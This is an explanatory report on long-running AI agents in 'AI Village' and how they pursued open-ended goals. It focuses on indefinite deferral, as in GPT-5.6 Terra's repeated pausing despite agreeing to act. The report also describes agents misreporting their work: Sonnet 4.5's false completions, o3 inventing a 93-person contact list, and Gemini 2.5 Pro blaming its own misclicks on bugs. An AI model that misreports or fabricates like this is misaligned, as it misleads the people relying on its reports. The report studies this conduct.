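| Claude Opus 5 | Disproving mathematical conjectures | About 480 disproofs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Animal welfare website | 122,729 pages |
| GLM-5.2 | Atlas of AI wellbeing | 81,364 "patterns" |
| Claude Fable 5 | Profit from a merchandise shop | About 20 orders and $360 profit |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Views on a YouTube channel | Little activity and long pauses |

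Producing a lot was therefore more common than waiting, but an agent can produce a lot and still neglect its goal. AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5* reports that its subject wrote about eighty fables to accompany its products. In an August review of its own work, the agent said it had been optimising for "craft and goodwill" instead of sales. Another agent, the subject of AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5.1*, had to write a safety paper and maximise its citations. It finished the paper on 1 October, then spent five weeks recording downloads every day, and later admitted that this measured almost nothing about citations.

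GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-2026 model, is the closest recent case to indefinite deferral. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Terra* describes how the model opened a YouTube channel, posted a short video and soon adopted a policy of waiting for a "concrete trigger". In hundreds of later messages, it reported finding no defect, draft or mature evidence to justify acting. When an organiser asked why it was pausing 95 percent of the time, Terra agreed that the pauses should be "temporary and revisable, not an endpoint", but then went back to pausing.

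Terra could post videos, but it repeatedly waited and reported that nothing had changed. It described the pauses as temporary, which suggests that it still meant to act. But it had principled objections to posting on a schedule, so it may have decided against more uploads instead of postponing them. Terra was always waiting for better evidence, which it was unlikely to get because it posted almost nothing and so learned little about what people would watch. In November it acknowledged that it had not shown that posting less led to more views.

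Terra's next goal was to review entries in a census of AI agents, and it did this well. For example, it found ten posts attributed to the wrong agents. This change fits the idea that an open-ended measure of success encourages waiting, but in the new job Terra also had colleagues who needed its reviews.

GPT-5's goal was to be the Village's prankster without destroying anything of value. AI Digest's *GPT-5* reports that the agent's larger surprises stayed marked "NOT LIVE" for weeks while it ran hundreds of checks. After a reminder, it conceded that silently watching for pages to go live might not be very surprising. But it often could not launch anything because the hosting service kept returning an error page. It did create riddles and games that other agents played.

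The organisers also ran an automatic system that reminded agents when they seemed to be idling. Terra answered it with dozens of nearly identical replies a day. The system couldn't distinguish idling from deliberate monitoring, and the organisers switched it off in August after more than 40 mistaken reminders.

Claude Fable 5.1's paper, which studied 17 months of Village logs, found that 1,574 automated chat reminders produced no lasting change, but one edit to the agents' standing instructions raised their use of a certain kind of comment from 0 to 78 percent in three days. This doesn't show that standing instructions would cure deferral, because a habit of waiting is much harder to change than the use of a comment. The finding about reminders is compatible with Kozobarich's report that repeated reminders got Sonnet 4.5 working again, since that effect may not have lasted.

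The pattern therefore persists in some 2026 models but is not typical of them. The newest agents in the record were busy, though they had less time than Terra to fall into a routine of waiting. GPT-6 Sol, which joined in late September to search historical archives, had numbered its findings up to 2,902 by 5 November, and Gemini 4 Argon finished with 40,005 models in an atlas.

### Long runs outside the Village

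Reports from other deployments describe similar preparation. Kozobarich recounts an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, whose agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy. AutoGPT, an early program, used GPT-4 to pursue goals step by step in 2023. According to Second Thoughts' *GPT-5*, it made overly complex plans, repeated failed actions and lost track of what it was doing. AutoGPT's repetition looks more like losing track than deferral, and GPT-4 is too old to be much evidence about current models.

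The startup Emergence AI ran five 15-day simulations in 2026, each controlled by a different model. Angelo (2026) reports that the one run by Grok had 180 crimes and that its agents died out within four days. Crime and survival rates don't show whether an agent put off a step it meant to take.

### How reliable the record is

AI Village normally runs only one copy of each model, with one set of memories. If o3 wrote a spreadsheet into its notes, every later session began with that spreadsheet, so a single early choice could look like a lasting trait of the model. The agents also affect each other. In 2025, o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, and the other agents wasted more than eight hours on it. For these reasons, AI Village calls the record a set of existence proofs and advises caution in generalising from it.

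Language models wrote most of the goal summaries, and AI Digest warns that the summaries may contain mistakes. The benchmark summary gives the wrong length for the writing period and repeats Opus 4's inflated total. The agents' own reports can be just as unreliable. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an observer's account of a day in the Village, describes Sonnet 4.5 discovering its fourth false completion.

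When an observer sees only that a page isn't live, they can't tell whether a tool failed or the agent postponed the work. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro often attributed its own misclicks to software bugs, but GPT-5's hosting problems in 2026 were real. The Village's software is probably not the main problem, though. Binksmith reports that the organisers ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a different harness for four months and noticed no major difference in competence.

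Summaries are also more likely to include memorable episodes, such as an agent spending a week scrolling, than ordinary ones, such as an agent starting work promptly. Binksmith says the organisers can report only a fraction of what happens. The organisers have released more than a year of logs to researchers, who could look for deferral directly by collecting every note in which an agent plans a step for its next session and counting how often it postpones the step again.

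### Comparison with the task experiments

The Village adds evidence about agents that have weeks to work and must decide what counts as progress. Like the experiments, it shows that current agents can finish bounded jobs. AI Digest's *OpenStag Addons* describes a week in mid-2026 in which some agents played clients with a new project each day, and others produced press material, budgets and event plans for them. The same week, an agent free to choose its own goal wrote a thousand essays in one day. The comparison is loose because the organisers had put the most capable models in the client group.

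In AutoLab, agents ended two thirds of their runs early, while many Village agents kept producing pages for months. This difference may be partly because an AutoLab agent could end its run, whereas the Village's program keeps prompting an agent until the organisers change the goal. A Village agent that sees nothing more worth doing has to pause or find something to occupy it. Terra's pauses and GPT-5.4's history searches could therefore come from the same tendency that makes other agents stop too soon.

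The agents also responded differently to deadlines. The small search agents usually answered on their last permitted action. On 5 November 2026, the organisers announced that the four-month goals would end after two more days, and most agents carried on as before. Many had nothing left to submit because they had been publishing their work all along. Gemini 3.1 Pro responded by going into what it called "terminal standby".
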